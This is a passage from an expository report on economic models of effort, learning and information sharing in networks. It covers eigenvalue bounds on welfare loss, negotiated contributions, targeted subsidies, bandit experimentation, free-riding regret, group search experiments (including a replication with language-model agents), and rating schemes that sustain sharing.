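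### Why added links raise both welfare and the loss

If β stays the same, a new link creates new walks and removes none, so no agent's effort falls. The table shows the effect on the four-agent networks from the previous section, with β = 0.15.

| Network of four agents | Links | Largest eigenvalue | Equilibrium welfare | Optimal welfare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
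| Star | 3 | 1.73 | 3.49 | 3.97 | 1.14 |
| Ring | 4 | 2 | 4.08 | 5.00 | 1.23 |
| Ring with one diagonal | 5 | 2.56 | 5.22 | 8.53 | 1.64 |
| Clique | 6 | 3 | 6.61 | 20.00 | 3.03 |

Adding the last diagonal raises welfare from 5.22 to 6.61 in this model, whereas it lowered welfare in the free-riding model. It also nearly doubles the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare. Each new neighbour makes an agent's own effort more rewarding, but also adds someone whose benefit the agent ignores when choosing how much to do. In the clique, each agent does 1.82 units, while the optimum is 10.

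This assumes that a new link doesn't weaken the existing ones. If agents divide a fixed amount of time among their neighbours, and so respond to their neighbours' average effort, β falls as *d* rises and β*d* stays the same. Every regular network then has the same equilibrium and loss.

### The largest eigenvalue

In irregular networks, degree doesn't predict the welfare loss. The ring and the star of 100 agents from the first section both have an average degree of about 2. With β = 0.04, equilibrium welfare is 59.1 on the ring and 93.0 on the star, and the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is 1.01 on the ring and 1.70 on the star. The highest degree doesn't predict the loss either. The star's centre has 99 links, which would give β*d* = 3.96, and a regular network with that value has no equilibrium, although the star does.

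The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, works for both kinds of network. In the star, λ₁ is √99, or about 9.95, because if the centre has the number √99 and each leaf has the number 1, the numbers of every agent's neighbours sum to √99 times its own. In a regular network, λ₁ is the degree. λ₁ measures how fast the number of walks grows with their length, so over many rounds each round of reactions is on average βλ₁ times as large as the one before. Ballester and colleagues prove that there is a unique equilibrium if βλ₁ is below 1. The optimum exists if 2βλ₁ is below 1.

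Replacing *d* with λ₁ in the ratio for regular networks gives an upper limit on the loss in any network. Equilibrium and optimal efforts both split into patterns, one for each eigenvector. For a pattern with eigenvalue λ, the ratio is (1 − βλ)²/(1 − 2βλ). The ratio for the whole network is a weighted average of these ratios, so it cannot exceed the ratio for λ₁, which is the largest. For the star of 100 agents, the limit is 1.78 and the actual ratio is 1.70. For the two irregular networks in the table that have links, the limit equals the actual ratio to two decimals.

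Corbo and colleagues find that, when β is high enough, the connected network with the highest equilibrium welfare for a given number of agents and links is the one with the largest λ₁. If there are only just enough links to connect everyone, this is the star. With a few more links in a large network, it is a star in which one leaf is also linked to some of the other leaves. In their simulations, the same kind of hub-like network gave the highest equilibrium welfare at lower values of β. However, agents in these networks still fall far short of the welfare they could achieve.

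### When neighbours' efforts get in the way

The same formulas hold if β is negative, as long as it isn't too large in absolute value. What each neighbour does then reduces the return on an agent's own effort. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, give the example of firms that invest first and then compete in the same market. On the ring of four with β = −0.15, each agent does 1/1.3 = 0.77 units in equilibrium, while the optimum is 1/1.6 = 0.63. Agents do too much because each ignores the harm to its neighbours.

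The ratio is 1.06, compared with 1.23 at β = 0.15, because each round of reactions now partly reverses the one before. Links also lower welfare, from 2 for four isolated agents to 1.18 on the ring and 0.95 in the clique. The ring's lowest eigenvalue sets a limit of β = −1/4, below which a planner would no longer want everyone to do the same amount and the formula for the optimum stops applying.

Efforts were also substitutes in the previous section, but there the agents did too little. Agents do too much when their effort harms their neighbours and too little when it helps them, regardless of whether the neighbours respond by doing more or less.

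### Negotiated contributions

Agents who can make binding agreements can each promise more effort in return for more effort from others. Elliott and Golub (2019), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, work out when such agreements can benefit everyone. They assume only that an agent's effort lowers its own payoff and raises the payoffs of others, without specifying a payoff formula.

Elliott and Golub's main tool is the benefits matrix. Its entry for agents *i* and *j* is the benefit to *i* of one more unit of effort from *j*, divided by the net cost to *i* of one more unit of its own. This is how many units *i* would give in exchange for one of *j*'s. They prove that an outcome in which everyone contributes is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, exactly when the matrix's spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is 1. If it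 is above 1, everyone can gain by doing more together, and if it is below 1, everyone can gain by doing less.

Suppose that each agent on the ring of four does 2 units, with β = 0.15. One more unit costs an agent 2 and brings it 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.6, a net cost of 0.4. An extra unit from a neighbour is worth 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 to it, so the entry for each neighbour is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. With two neighbours each, the spectral radius is 1.5, and more effort would benefit everyone. At 2.5 units, the optimum, the radius is 1, and at 3 units it is 0.82. (The theorem assumes payoffs that are concave in everyone's efforts taken together, which these aren't, so the example only illustrates the test.)

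The spectral radius depends on cycles in which each agent helps the next. In one of Elliott and Golub's examples, wind carries pollution from town X to towns Y and Z and from Y to Z, and a river carries Z's waste to X. To simplify, ignore X's effect on Z and suppose that each unit of clean-up costs a town 1. A unit is worth 2 to X if Z does it, 1 to Y if X does it, and 0.75 to Z if Y does it. No two towns can make a deal without the third, because help flows only one way between any two. But if Z cleans up 1 unit, X 1.8 units and Y 1.6 units, each town gains 0.2. An agent that offers others very little can therefore be essential to an agreement if it completes a cycle.

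An outcome with a spectral radius of 1 can be Pareto efficient without having the highest welfare, since an extra unit from one agent may still bring the others much more than it costs. Elliott and Golub study Lindahl outcomes in particular, which would result if each agent paid a personal price for every other agent's effort and received payment for its own. In these outcomes, an agent's contribution equals the sum of the others' contributions, each weighted by the corresponding entry in the benefits matrix. An agent's contribution therefore depends on the benefits it receives rather than those it provides.

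This can lead to surprising choices. In another of their examples, a team of three can admit one new member, and only the third member's work helps both of the others. All three do best by admitting the candidate who helps the third member, because this raises the third member's contribution from 0.29 to 0.39, compared with 0.34 and 0.32 for the other two candidates.

Elliott and Golub also describe a bargaining game that leads to Lindahl outcomes. Agents take turns proposing the ratios in which everyone should contribute, and the others either veto the proposal or state the most they will contribute. In every efficient equilibrium, they immediately agree on a Lindahl outcome. An outsider who sets up the negotiations needn't know who benefits from whom, but the agents must know each other's preferences, and their agreement must be binding.

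### Targeted incentives

Where binding agreements aren't possible, a planner can use a subsidy per unit of effort, described by Jackson and Zenou, that leads each agent to choose the optimum on its own. In this model, the subsidy is half the amount by which the agent's optimal effort exceeds 1. On the ring of four with β = 0.15, it is 0.75 for everyone. On the star, it is 0.80 for the centre and 0.39 for each leaf.

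The planner must finance the subsidies with taxes that don't depend on effort. These transfers are much larger than the welfare gains, at 7.5 for a gain of 0.92 in the ring and 180 for a gain of 13.4 in the clique. The planner also has to know every link and the exact value of β. If β in the clique is 0.16 rather than 0.15, the right subsidy is 12 rather than 4.5.

Galeotti and colleagues study a planner with a limited budget who can change each agent's standalone return to effort, which is the 1 in the best reply above. The cost is the sum of the squared changes. They split any plan into patterns defined by the network's eigenvectors. A pattern with eigenvalue λ changes equilibrium efforts by 1/(1 − βλ) times its own size. On the star with three leaves and β = 0.15, raising the centre's return by √3 times as much as each leaf's changes each agent's effort by 1.35 times the change in its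 return. If the planner instead raises the centre's return and lowers the leaves' in the same proportions, the multiplier is only 0.79.

When efforts are complements, the best plan gives more weight to patterns with high eigenvalues. As the budget grows, each agent's change becomes nearly proportional to its eigenvector centrality, which is its entry in the pattern for λ₁. When efforts are substitutes (β is negative), the best plan gives more weight to patterns with low eigenvalues. It raises the returns of some agents and lowers those of their neighbours, so that neighbours' efforts don't crowd each other out.

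How much the planner must know depends on its budget. With a very large budget, it needs to know the network and the sign of β, but not the size of β or the agents' initial returns. With a moderate budget, the same rule is nearly as good if λ₁ is well above the second-largest eigenvalue, as in a cohesive network. In a network of two communities with few links between them, these eigenvalues are almost equal, and the best plan depends heavily on the agents' initial returns. Galeotti and colleagues show that a planner who knows only the average value of each agent's return should act as if these averages were the true values.

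The rule also depends on the assumption that the cost of a change is proportional to the square of its size. If the cost were proportional to the size itself, the best plan would spend the whole budget on a single agent. Under any of these plans, agents still ignore the benefits to their neighbours, so the source of the loss remains. On a regular network, raising everyone's return by the same proportion raises both equilibrium and optimal welfare but leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

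Kor, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks*, let the planner also strengthen or weaken links, up to a maximum strength. If initial returns are negligible and no link reaches its limits, the best change to a link is proportional to the product of the two agents' eigenvector centralities. With a large enough budget, the best network is a clique if efforts are complements. If they are substitutes, it splits the agents into two groups of equal or nearly equal size, with every possible link between the groups and none within them. By their formula, with β = 0.15 and a very large budget, a planner who can turn the ring of four into a clique achieves 1.62 times the welfare of one who can change only the returns.

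Changing links also affects how the gains are distributed. In a fixed star with three leaves, the centre's payoff approaches three times that of a leaf as the budget grows, while in the clique all payoffs become equal. But at moderate budgets, changing the links can increase inequality. In a five-agent example from Kor and colleagues, it lowers the smallest share of the total payoff from 18.8 to 16.8 per cent at a budget of 4, though at a budget of 8 everyone gets 20 per cent.

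This planner has to know the strength of every existing link and what it costs to change. When efforts are substitutes, even that may not be enough. Kor and colleagues prove that choosing which agents to put on which side is NP-hard even if all agents start with the same returns, meaning that no known method solves the problem quickly for every large network.

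## Finding things out and passing them on

In the models of the last two sections, effort always produces something, and neighbours benefit from it straight away. Finding something out is less certain. A trial may fail because the thing being tried is useless, each failure is a reason to give up, and a discovery takes time to reach agents who are several links away. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn combine these features in a model of agents who try out a new technology, such as a crop or a drug. The model is a bandit problem (named after slot machines), in which an agent can learn what an option is worth only by choosing it.

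### When to stop trying

The technology is either good or worthless, and all agents initially believe that it is good with probability *p*. Trying it costs *c* per unit of time. If it is good, an agent who keeps trying it succeeds at random times, on average once per unit of time, and each success is worth *x* > *c*. A worthless technology never succeeds, so a single success proves that the technology is good. Agents see their neighbours' successes but not their efforts, so a farmer whose neighbour has harvested nothing can't tell whether the crop failed or the neighbour never planted it. Agents discount future payoffs at rate *r*, so a payoff at time *t* is worth e⁻ʳᵗ times the same payoff now, and being able to use a good technology for ever is worth *y* = (*x* − *c*)/*r*.

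Suppose that *x* = 2, *c* = 1 and *r* = 1, so that *y* = 1, and that the initial belief is 0.6, which makes the odds that the technology is good 1.5 to 1. (The figures in this example are original calculations from the paper's formulas.) A good technology produces nothing during a trial of length *t* with probability e⁻ᵗ, so a failed trial of that length multiplies the odds by e⁻ᵗ. For a lone agent, a first success is worth *x* + *y* = 3, so trying for a moment longer brings in 3*p* per unit of time and costs 1. The agent therefore stops when *p* falls to 1/3. The odds are then 0.5 to 1, a third of their initial value, and reaching them takes ln 3, or about 1.10 units of time. A good technology goes that long without a success one time in three, and the lone agent then abandons it.

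Neighbours shorten this trial in two ways. If they have had no successes so far, the agent becomes more pessimistic. And if they may succeed later, the agent's own success is worth less to it, because it might have learned the same thing for free. When neighbours' successes arrive at a constant rate *b*, trying for a moment longer pays as long as

*p* × (*x* + *y* × *r*/(*r* + *b*)) > *c*.

With no neighbours, *b* is 0 and the agent stops at a belief of 1/3. With one neighbour who tries all the time, *b* is 1 and the agent stops at 0.4. As *b* grows without limit, the stopping belief rises towards *c*/*x* = 1/2, where the expected immediate payoff from a trial equals its cost. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that each agent's best plan is to try at full effort until some cutoff time and then stop, starting again only if a neighbour succeeds. Agents that expect more news from their neighbours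 have earlier cutoffs.

### Cliques, lines and stars

In a clique, the agent who stops last expects no further news from anyone, so it faces the same choice as a lone agent and stops at a belief of 1/3. Since everyone in a clique sees the same successes, the members' trials add up to ln 3 whatever the size of the group. Each of *n* members tries for (ln 3)/*n*, because everyone prefers to try early rather than late. (In the static free-riding model, nothing fixed how a clique divides the work. Here impatience does.)

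A clique of ten therefore misses a good technology just as often as a lone agent, but it decides ten times as fast and its members share the cost. Each member's payoff is 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a lone agent, and it approaches 0.40 as the clique grows. In a clique of a thousand, each member tries the technology for 0.0011 units of time. If each tried it for 0.005 instead, the group would miss a good technology less than 1 per cent of the time, at almost no cost to anybody, and each payoff would be close to 0.60, the payoff from learning the truth immediately at no cost. In a very large clique, the price of anarchy is therefore 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The equilibrium is unique, so the price of stability is also 1.5.

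On an infinite line, each agent tries for about 0.30 units of time. The agent and its two neighbours have then tried for 0.91 units in total, less than a lone agent would, but the agent stops because it expects more news from further along the line. If Kata succeeds early and her neighbour John does not, John keeps trying because he saw her succeed. When he succeeds too, his neighbour Iris sees it and starts again. From Iris's point of view, John is still trying with probability 1 − e⁻⁰·³⁰, or 0.26. This probability stays the same over time. The longer Iris waits, the more likely it is that news has reached John from the other side, but his lack of success is evidence against it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

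With two neighbours, Iris therefore receives news of a good technology at a steady rate of 0.52, and she is certain to hear of it eventually. The chance that she has still heard nothing of a good technology falls to one in three at time 0.66, but to one in twenty only at about 4.3, when discounting has reduced the value of a gain to about 1.4 per cent of its value at the start. Her payoff is 0.38, about the same as in a clique of ten. Agents in the line never permanently abandon a good technology, but their payoff is still slightly lower than in a very large clique, where agents do so a third of the time.

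In a star with very many leaves, some leaf succeeds almost immediately if the technology is good. The centre sees this, so it barely tries the technology beforehand and gets 0.60. The leaves see only the centre, so they can learn from one another's successes only once the centre itself succeeds. This takes one unit of time on average, however many leaves have succeeded. A leaf therefore tries for ln 1.5 = 0.41, longer than an agent on the line, and gets 0.38. If the initial belief is below 1/2 and there are enough leaves, the centre tries nothing until a leaf succeeds.

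The bottleneck depends on the assumption that the centre can't tell one leaf about another's success, which is more realistic for farmers who watch each other's fields than for colleagues who write to each other.

### How many links are best

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's first theorem concerns large networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours and the links are otherwise random. Total information never rises as the network becomes denser. Payoffs are highest when each agent's number of neighbours grows without limit as the population grows but becomes a vanishing share of it. Having as many neighbours as the square root of the population meets this condition, which means 1,000 neighbours each in a population of a million. In the running example, with an initial belief of 0.6, the results are as follows.

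| Network | Chance of never recognising a good technology | Payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 33% | 0.27 |
| Infinite line | 0 | 0.38 |
| Large random network, four neighbours each | 0 | 0.46 |
| Large random network, many neighbours but a vanishing share | 0 | 0.60 |
| Large random network, each linked to 10% of the others | 1.4% | 0.59 |
| Large random network, each linked to 50% of the others | 21% | 0.47 |
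| Very large clique | 33% | 0.40 |

At a belief of 0.6, the expected immediate payoff is enough to justify a trial, so an agent starts trying even if it expects to learn from others. Only failures it has already seen can make it stop. An agent linked to half the population sees half of all the failures while it is still trying, which soon discourages it. An agent with many neighbours who make up only a tiny share of the population sees almost none of the failures. Agents linked this way keep trying long enough that someone is certain to discover a good technology, and because any two agents are only a few links apart, the discovery reaches everyone almost at once.

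If the initial belief is between 1/3 and 1/2, an agent may prefer not to try. An agent who succeeds no longer needs the news it was waiting for, so trying is worthwhile only if *p*(*x* + *y*) − *c* is at least the value of waiting. Somebody has to be willing to go first, and that agent can't expect more than *p*(*x* + *y*) − *c*, so no network can give its worst-off agent more than this in equilibrium. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn use this limit as their benchmark for welfare. With a belief of 0.45 it is 0.35, although immediate knowledge would be worth 0.45.

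As before, large random networks reach the benchmark when agents have many neighbours who are a vanishing share of the population. But agents are certain to learn the truth only if their number of neighbours also stays below a fixed multiple of the natural logarithm of the population. With a belief of 0.45 the multiple is about 4, which gives roughly 55 neighbours in a population of a million. This figure is approximate because the theorem describes the limit of ever larger populations. With 110 neighbours, society would miss a good technology about 12 per cent of the time. Payoffs would still be 0.35, because agents get the news sooner, which exactly makes up for the news being less complete.

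The second theorem concerns networks with a core of agents linked to everybody, while the remaining agents are linked only to the core. A star has a core of one. The pattern is the same, with the size of the core in place of the degree, but the conflict between learning and payoffs is sharper. With a belief of 0.45, society is certain to learn the truth if the core has three members or fewer, but payoffs outside the core reach 0.35 only if it has four or more, so no core size achieves both.

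Missing links matter in these results because they delay news. The paper's conclusion describes a very large clique whose members see each other's successes only after a fixed delay. With a belief of 0.45, everyone eventually learns the truth if the delay is longer than 0.25 units of time. If the delay is shorter, payoffs reach the benchmark but the group may miss a good technology.

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn suggest a test for whether a real network is sparse or dense. If a farmer would try a new crop even if she knew that some farmers elsewhere had already succeeded with it, the network is sparse, and faster diffusion tends to help. If she would wait for the news to reach her, the network is dense, and more links may do harm. They also cite a study of the American shale gas industry, in which rules requiring firms to disclose the chemicals they used led them to learn more from each other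 and innovate less. The model leaves out some reasons to try early, such as higher profits for the first firm to succeed.

### Small groups

*Learning faster or more precisely?* (Wuggenig, 2014) compares cliques, rings and stars of limited size. Agents can experiment with a risky option in only two rounds, though they may switch to it later if they hear that it is good. They see their neighbours' choices and the results, and they pass on verifiable reports of what they have heard. News therefore travels one link per round, even through agents who have stopped experimenting.

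In one of Wuggenig's examples, twelve agents have a discount factor of 0.9. The risky option brings an average of 1 per round if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and each use of a good option reveals that it is good with probability 0.2. A lone agent tries the option if its belief that the option is good is above 0.26. In a clique, agents put in full effort only above 0.46, and part of their effort between 0.26 and 0.46. On the ring, full effort in the first round begins at 0.34. Effort on the ring is never lower than in the clique. At a belief of 0.35, for example, her formula implies that each clique member devotes only 33 per cent of its effort to the risky option, while each agent on the ring devotes all of it.

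However, more effort doesn't always mean higher payoffs. As long as agents on the ring hold back some of their effort, they get the same payoff as in the clique, because their extra trials only make up for the delay in getting news. These agents are indifferent between trying and waiting, so their payoff depends only on their belief, for the same reason as in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's benchmark. When everyone in both networks tries at full effort, the clique is better because news arrives sooner. The ring is more accurate, though. When all trials fail, its agents have evidence from more failures, so they are less likely to be giving up on a good option.

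The star can beat the clique even when links are free. Its centre experiments at full effort when its belief is above 0.46 and not at all below that. At low beliefs the leaves can fully make up for the centre's missing trials, and the centre learns from theirs. At higher beliefs the leaves are already at full effort, and the star does worse than the clique. Wuggenig compares only equilibria in which agents in the same position behave alike, and she expects that a clique would do better if some of its members experimented and others didn't. The star's advantage may therefore come from dividing the work unequally.

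The advantage also fades as the group grows. Wuggenig compared the three networks across many combinations of discount factor and success rate, with a belief of 0.45 and no link costs. With five agents, the clique is best in 37.4 per cent of the combinations, the star in 17.6 per cent and the ring in 7.4 per cent, and the rest are ties. With 25 agents, the clique is best in 61.2 per cent and the star in 1.3 per cent, and the ring is never best. This agrees with the large networks in the table above, where the clique also beats the line. Wuggenig's comparison leaves out networks that are denser than the star and ring but sparser than the clique, which have the highest payoffs in large populations. With a cost of 0.001 per link, a clique of 25, which needs 300 links, is never the best of the three.

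In these equilibria, agents respond to what they have learned and not to who has slacked. If agents can see each other's efforts, they might threaten to stop trying the technology as soon as anyone shirks. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, show that such threats can remove free-riding entirely when everyone sees everyone else and the news arrives as a noisy stream of small gains and losses. Each piece of news then changes beliefs only slightly, so after a defection it still makes sense for everyone to stop. The threat is not credible when a single success proves that the technology works, as in the models of Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn and of Wuggenig, because after a success everyone wants to use it, including those who threatened to stop. Hörner, Klein and Rady also mention a laboratory experiment with conclusive successes, in which participants took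 turns trying and did not behave as the best equilibrium predicts.

### What a free-rider gains

Computer scientists usually study bandit problems that have many rounds and several options, and they weight every round equally. They measure performance by regret, the difference between what an agent could have earned by always choosing the best option and what it did earn. A lone agent's regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, because the agent has to keep going back occasionally to options that look poor in case one of them is really the best.

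*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) shows that a free-rider can avoid the losses from exploring by watching another agent that learns only from its own choices. If the other agent tries each option often enough, the free-rider's regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds they play. The number of trials required grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and standard learning algorithms already make that many.

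The free-rider may not even need to see the rewards. If the other agent's regret becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds, it must be choosing the best option nearly all the time, so its choices alone reveal which option that is. A company could therefore profit from its competitors' research just by seeing which products they stick with. Seeing choices is not enough when agents have different tastes. To free-ride on other people's restaurant visits, a diner has to know both what those people care about and how much they enjoyed each meal, and the diner's own tastes must be a combination of theirs.

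Celis and Salehi (2018), in *Lean From Thy Neighbor*, work out how much an agent on a network gains from its neighbours' trials. Their agents use a standard algorithm that gives each option a score, made up of its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the number of trials grows, and then choose the option with the highest score. The only change is that each agent counts its neighbours' trials as if they were its own. If an option's average reward is Δ below the best, and the neighbours have tried it *m* times by round *t*, the regret that the option causes is at most the largest value over all rounds of

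2α ln *t* / Δ − *m*Δ,

or zero if this is negative, plus the constant α/(α − 2). Here α is a number above 2 that sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose two options have average rewards that differ by 0.5, α is 3 and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. Without neighbours, the limit on regret is 110.5 + 3 = 113.5. Each time a neighbour tries the worse option, the agent needs one fewer trial of its own, which lowers the 110.5 by 0.5. If the neighbours' trials of the worse option stay above 24 ln *t* throughout, reaching 221 by the end, only the 3 remains. A single neighbour who tries options at random often enough can provide this many trials, while a neighbour who always makes the same choice hardly helps.

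In a clique of *b* agents who all use the algorithm, each has about 1/*b* of a lone agent's regret, so their total regret is about the same as one agent's. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's clique also experiments only as much as one agent would, but its members are impatient and stop at a belief of 1/3, sometimes wrongly. An agent who counts every round equally would lose too much by abandoning the best option for good, so it keeps checking, and a large clique of such agents learns which option is best with only a small regret for each member.

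Celis and Salehi conclude that it is approximately a Nash equilibrium for everyone to use their algorithm, because no other algorithm does much better, whatever an agent's neighbours do. The equilibrium is only approximate, which leaves room for some free-riding. An agent in a clique could probably gain by leaving its share of the checking to the others. The gain is small in a large clique, but every member has the same incentive.

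### Groups searching for a solution

Networks can also affect discovery when nobody is trying to free-ride. In 2007 Lazer and Friedman simulated agents searching for good solutions to a complex problem. An agent copied a neighbour who was doing better, if there was one, and otherwise tried a small change to its own solution. Agents in networks that spread solutions slowly could end up with better ones than agents in networks that spread them quickly. In a fast network, everyone soon copies the same decent solution and nobody searches elsewhere. The agents followed fixed rules, so weaker incentives can't explain the difference.

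Mason and Watts (2012) tested this on people in *Collaborative learning in networks*, a series of 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16. The players searched a two-dimensional map for high payoffs over fifteen rounds, and in each round they saw where their neighbours had searched and what they had earned. Each player had three neighbours in all eight networks, so density was the same, but the average number of steps between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. Groups with shorter paths did better, even on complex maps, which contradicts the simulations. Mason and Watts's explanation is that players copied their neighbours only some of the time and not exactly, so the groups stayed spread out enough to benefit from information travelling quickly.

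*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the same eight networks and 60 new maps at three levels of difficulty. Each of the 16 players was a separate copy of gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, instructed to maximize the sum of its own payoffs. A second version added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to choose their first location at random. For comparison, the researchers had two statistical search programs play the same maps, and they reanalysed 232 of the games that people had played. Each type of artificial player played 480 games.

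| Players | Change in average payoff for each extra step between players | Share of choices close to a neighbour's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | −4.65 | 54% |
| AI agents, standard instructions | −0.41 | 77% |
| AI agents, random first choice | −1.37 | 86% |
| Statistical program, first version | −0.99 | 74% |
| Statistical program, second version | −1.26 | 75% |

Shorter paths helped everyone except the AI agents with standard instructions, whose result can't be distinguished from no effect. For humans, the effect was about 8 points between the two most different networks, but the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect from the number of games. An effect this large would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time if each game counts separately, but 8 per cent of the time if one compares only the averages of the eight networks. The size of the human effect also can't be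 compared with the others because the maps were different. Like Mason and Watts, the researchers found no sign that slow networks do better on difficult maps.

With standard instructions, the AI agents started at the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so the whole group learned the same thing in the first round. Adding a sentence that told them to start at random raised average payoffs by 9.44 points, while the best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points for every type of artificial player. The AI agents also copied less selectively than people did. The correlation between how often a player copied and how much it earned was 0.25 for the AI agents with standard instructions, 0.69 for people and almost 0.9 for the statistical programs. By the final round, the network no longer affected payoffs for any artificial player, because everyone had gathered in the same small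 area. The AI results come from a single older model with one set of instructions, so newer models might spread out without being told to.

Other experiments support Lazer and Friedman. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, held 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists looked for better statistical models. Some groups were cliques, while in others each person saw the work of only four neighbours on a ring. In every trial, the ring's average and best solutions were both better than the clique's. Participants could improve their own solution only in small steps, but they could adopt someone else's at once, however different it was. The 2007 simulations used nearly the same rules. In the map game, a player could jump to any location without copying anyone, so early agreement did less harm.

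Which network does better also depends on how people copy. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that fast networks do better when individuals adopt the most common solution among their contacts, and slow networks do better when individuals copy whoever has the highest payoff. Copying the majority slows the spread of any single solution, so it partly substitutes for having fewer links. Delaying copying can have the same effect. *Copy or collaborate?* models groups that work on solutions together for at least one round before they start to copy, and in these groups a clique beats a line on both the best and the average solution.

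Dense ties may also help with one part of a problem and hinder another. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) had networks of 16 people solve a complex problem. They found that people in tightly clustered networks gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories about what it meant.

The map game gave players a reason to free-ride, because a player who tried an unknown location risked a poor payoff in that round, while its three neighbours saw the result without taking that risk. But neither the original experiment nor the repetition compared these groups with groups whose members earned a share of the total, so neither shows how much this incentive reduced exploration. In the data scientists' competitions, a leader board rewarded people for improving their score, whether through their own work or by copying. In the map game, the software automatically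 showed each player's results to its neighbours, so players never had to decide whether to share what they had found.

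## Sharing in return for future sharing

Unlike the players in the map game, agents often have to decide whether to pass on what they have found, and sending it takes time, money or battery power. The sender gains nothing directly when a neighbour learns what it already knows, but it may still send if its neighbours will send something useful later. Xu, Song and van der Schaar (2013), in *Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents*, worked out how much sharing this motive can support on a given network. (The worked figures and general formulas below are original derivations from their model, except where a source is named.)

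### Why nobody shares in a single round

In each period, an agent chooses how much to send to each neighbour, from 0 to 1 unit. Its payoff is the benefit from what its neighbours send, which has diminishing returns, minus the total it sends.

The paper's example concerns sensors that measure the same changing quantity, each with some error. A sensor that combines its own reading with its neighbours' readings gets a better estimate. Its payoff is

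4 − 4/(1 + received) − sent

where 4 is the average squared error of a single reading and 4/(1 + received) is the error that remains. The first unit an agent receives is worth 2 to it, and the second only 0.67. What the agent itself sends appears only as a cost, so it does best to send nothing, whatever the others do. Silence is therefore the only equilibrium, and everyone gets 0.

At the optimum, by contrast, each agent receives exactly 1 unit, because an extra unit is worth more to the recipient than it costs the sender only until the recipient has 1 unit in total. That unit is worth 2 and costs 1 to supply, so welfare equals the number of agents on every network in which each agent has a neighbour. The network affects only who can supply whom, and whether the suppliers get enough in return.

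### How ratings make sharing worthwhile

Suppose that an agent's neighbours stop sending to it for good once it has withheld something. Let *B* be the benefit it gets in each period, *C* the cost of what it sends and δ the discount factor. If it keeps sending, it gets *B* − *C* in every period, which is worth (*B* − *C*)/(1 − δ) in total. If it withholds, it gets *B* once and nothing afterwards. Sending is at least as good when

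δ × *B* ≥ *C*.

Xu and colleagues prove that their system of ratings can sustain a sharing plan if and only if this condition holds for every agent. In the three-agent line from the first section, each agent knew a fact worth 1 to each neighbour and lost 0.6 in total by telling the neighbours. If the agents have new facts in every period and share them, each agent at the ends gains 1 and loses 0.6 per period, and the one in the middle gains 2 and loses 0.6. Everyone is then willing to share if δ is at least 0.6, although nobody is in a single round.

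The threat works only if the neighbours know whom to punish. An agent whose neighbour sends less than usual can't tell whether that neighbour is slacking or rightly punishing somebody else. Xu and colleagues solve this by giving each agent a rating module, a piece of software or hardware that the agent can't tamper with. The modules first work out how much each agent should send to each neighbour, exchanging messages only with neighbouring modules. In every later period, each module recommends how much its agent should send to each neighbour, with less going to neighbours that have low ratings. The agent can ignore the recommendation. The module then checks what the agent did, raises or lowers its rating, and passes the new rating to the neighbouring modules.

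Two ratings, high and low, are enough. An agent that withholds drops to the low rating and receives nothing in the next period. It returns to the high rating if it still sends what the module recommends in that period. By withholding, an agent therefore avoids *C* now but loses *B* one period later, which gives the same condition as permanent exclusion.

This matters when modules make mistakes, because permanent exclusion would sooner or later shut out everyone. Xu and colleagues go further and lower a rating only with probability *C*/(δ*B*) when a module records a violation, which is just enough to deter. If *B* = 2, *C* = 1 and δ = 0.8, this probability is 0.625. With modules that misjudge 5 per cent of the time, an agent that always sends has the high rating about 97 per cent of the time. (The formula is slightly too lenient, because errors also make withholding harder to tell from sending.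 Allowing for this raises the probability to about 0.69.)

### The ring and the star

On a ring of four, the optimum is for each agent to send half a unit to each of its two neighbours. Each agent gets a benefit of 2 and gives up 1, so the optimum is sustainable whenever δ is at least 1/2.

In a star network of four agents, only the centre can supply the leaves. At the optimum, it sends one unit to each of the three leaves, which costs it 3, and receives a third of a unit from each, worth 2 in total. Even a perfectly patient centre would therefore withdraw. The leaves would then receive nothing and have no reason to send, so all sharing would stop.

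In the best sustainable plan, the centre sends less and the leaves send more. With δ = 1, the limiting case of perfect patience, the centre sends 0.75 to each leaf and receives about 0.43 from each. The centre's cost and benefit are both 2.25, so it gains nothing, while each leaf gains 1.29. Welfare is 3.86 instead of 4, a ratio of about 1.04.

The modules compute this plan without a central planner. Each module keeps a number, starting at zero, and raises it when the plan requires its agent to send more than the agent's future benefits justify. The neighbouring modules add this number to the cost of each unit that agent sends, so they request less from it. They also have their own agents send it more, because its benefits now count for more. On the star, the centre's number settles at 0.31, so the modules treat each unit from the centre as if it cost 1.31 instead of 1.

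Xu and colleagues call the ratio of optimal to sustainable welfare the price of anarchy. In this report's terms, it is the price of stability, because permanent silence is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Silence gives everyone a payoff of 0, so the price of anarchy under this report's definition is infinite on every network.

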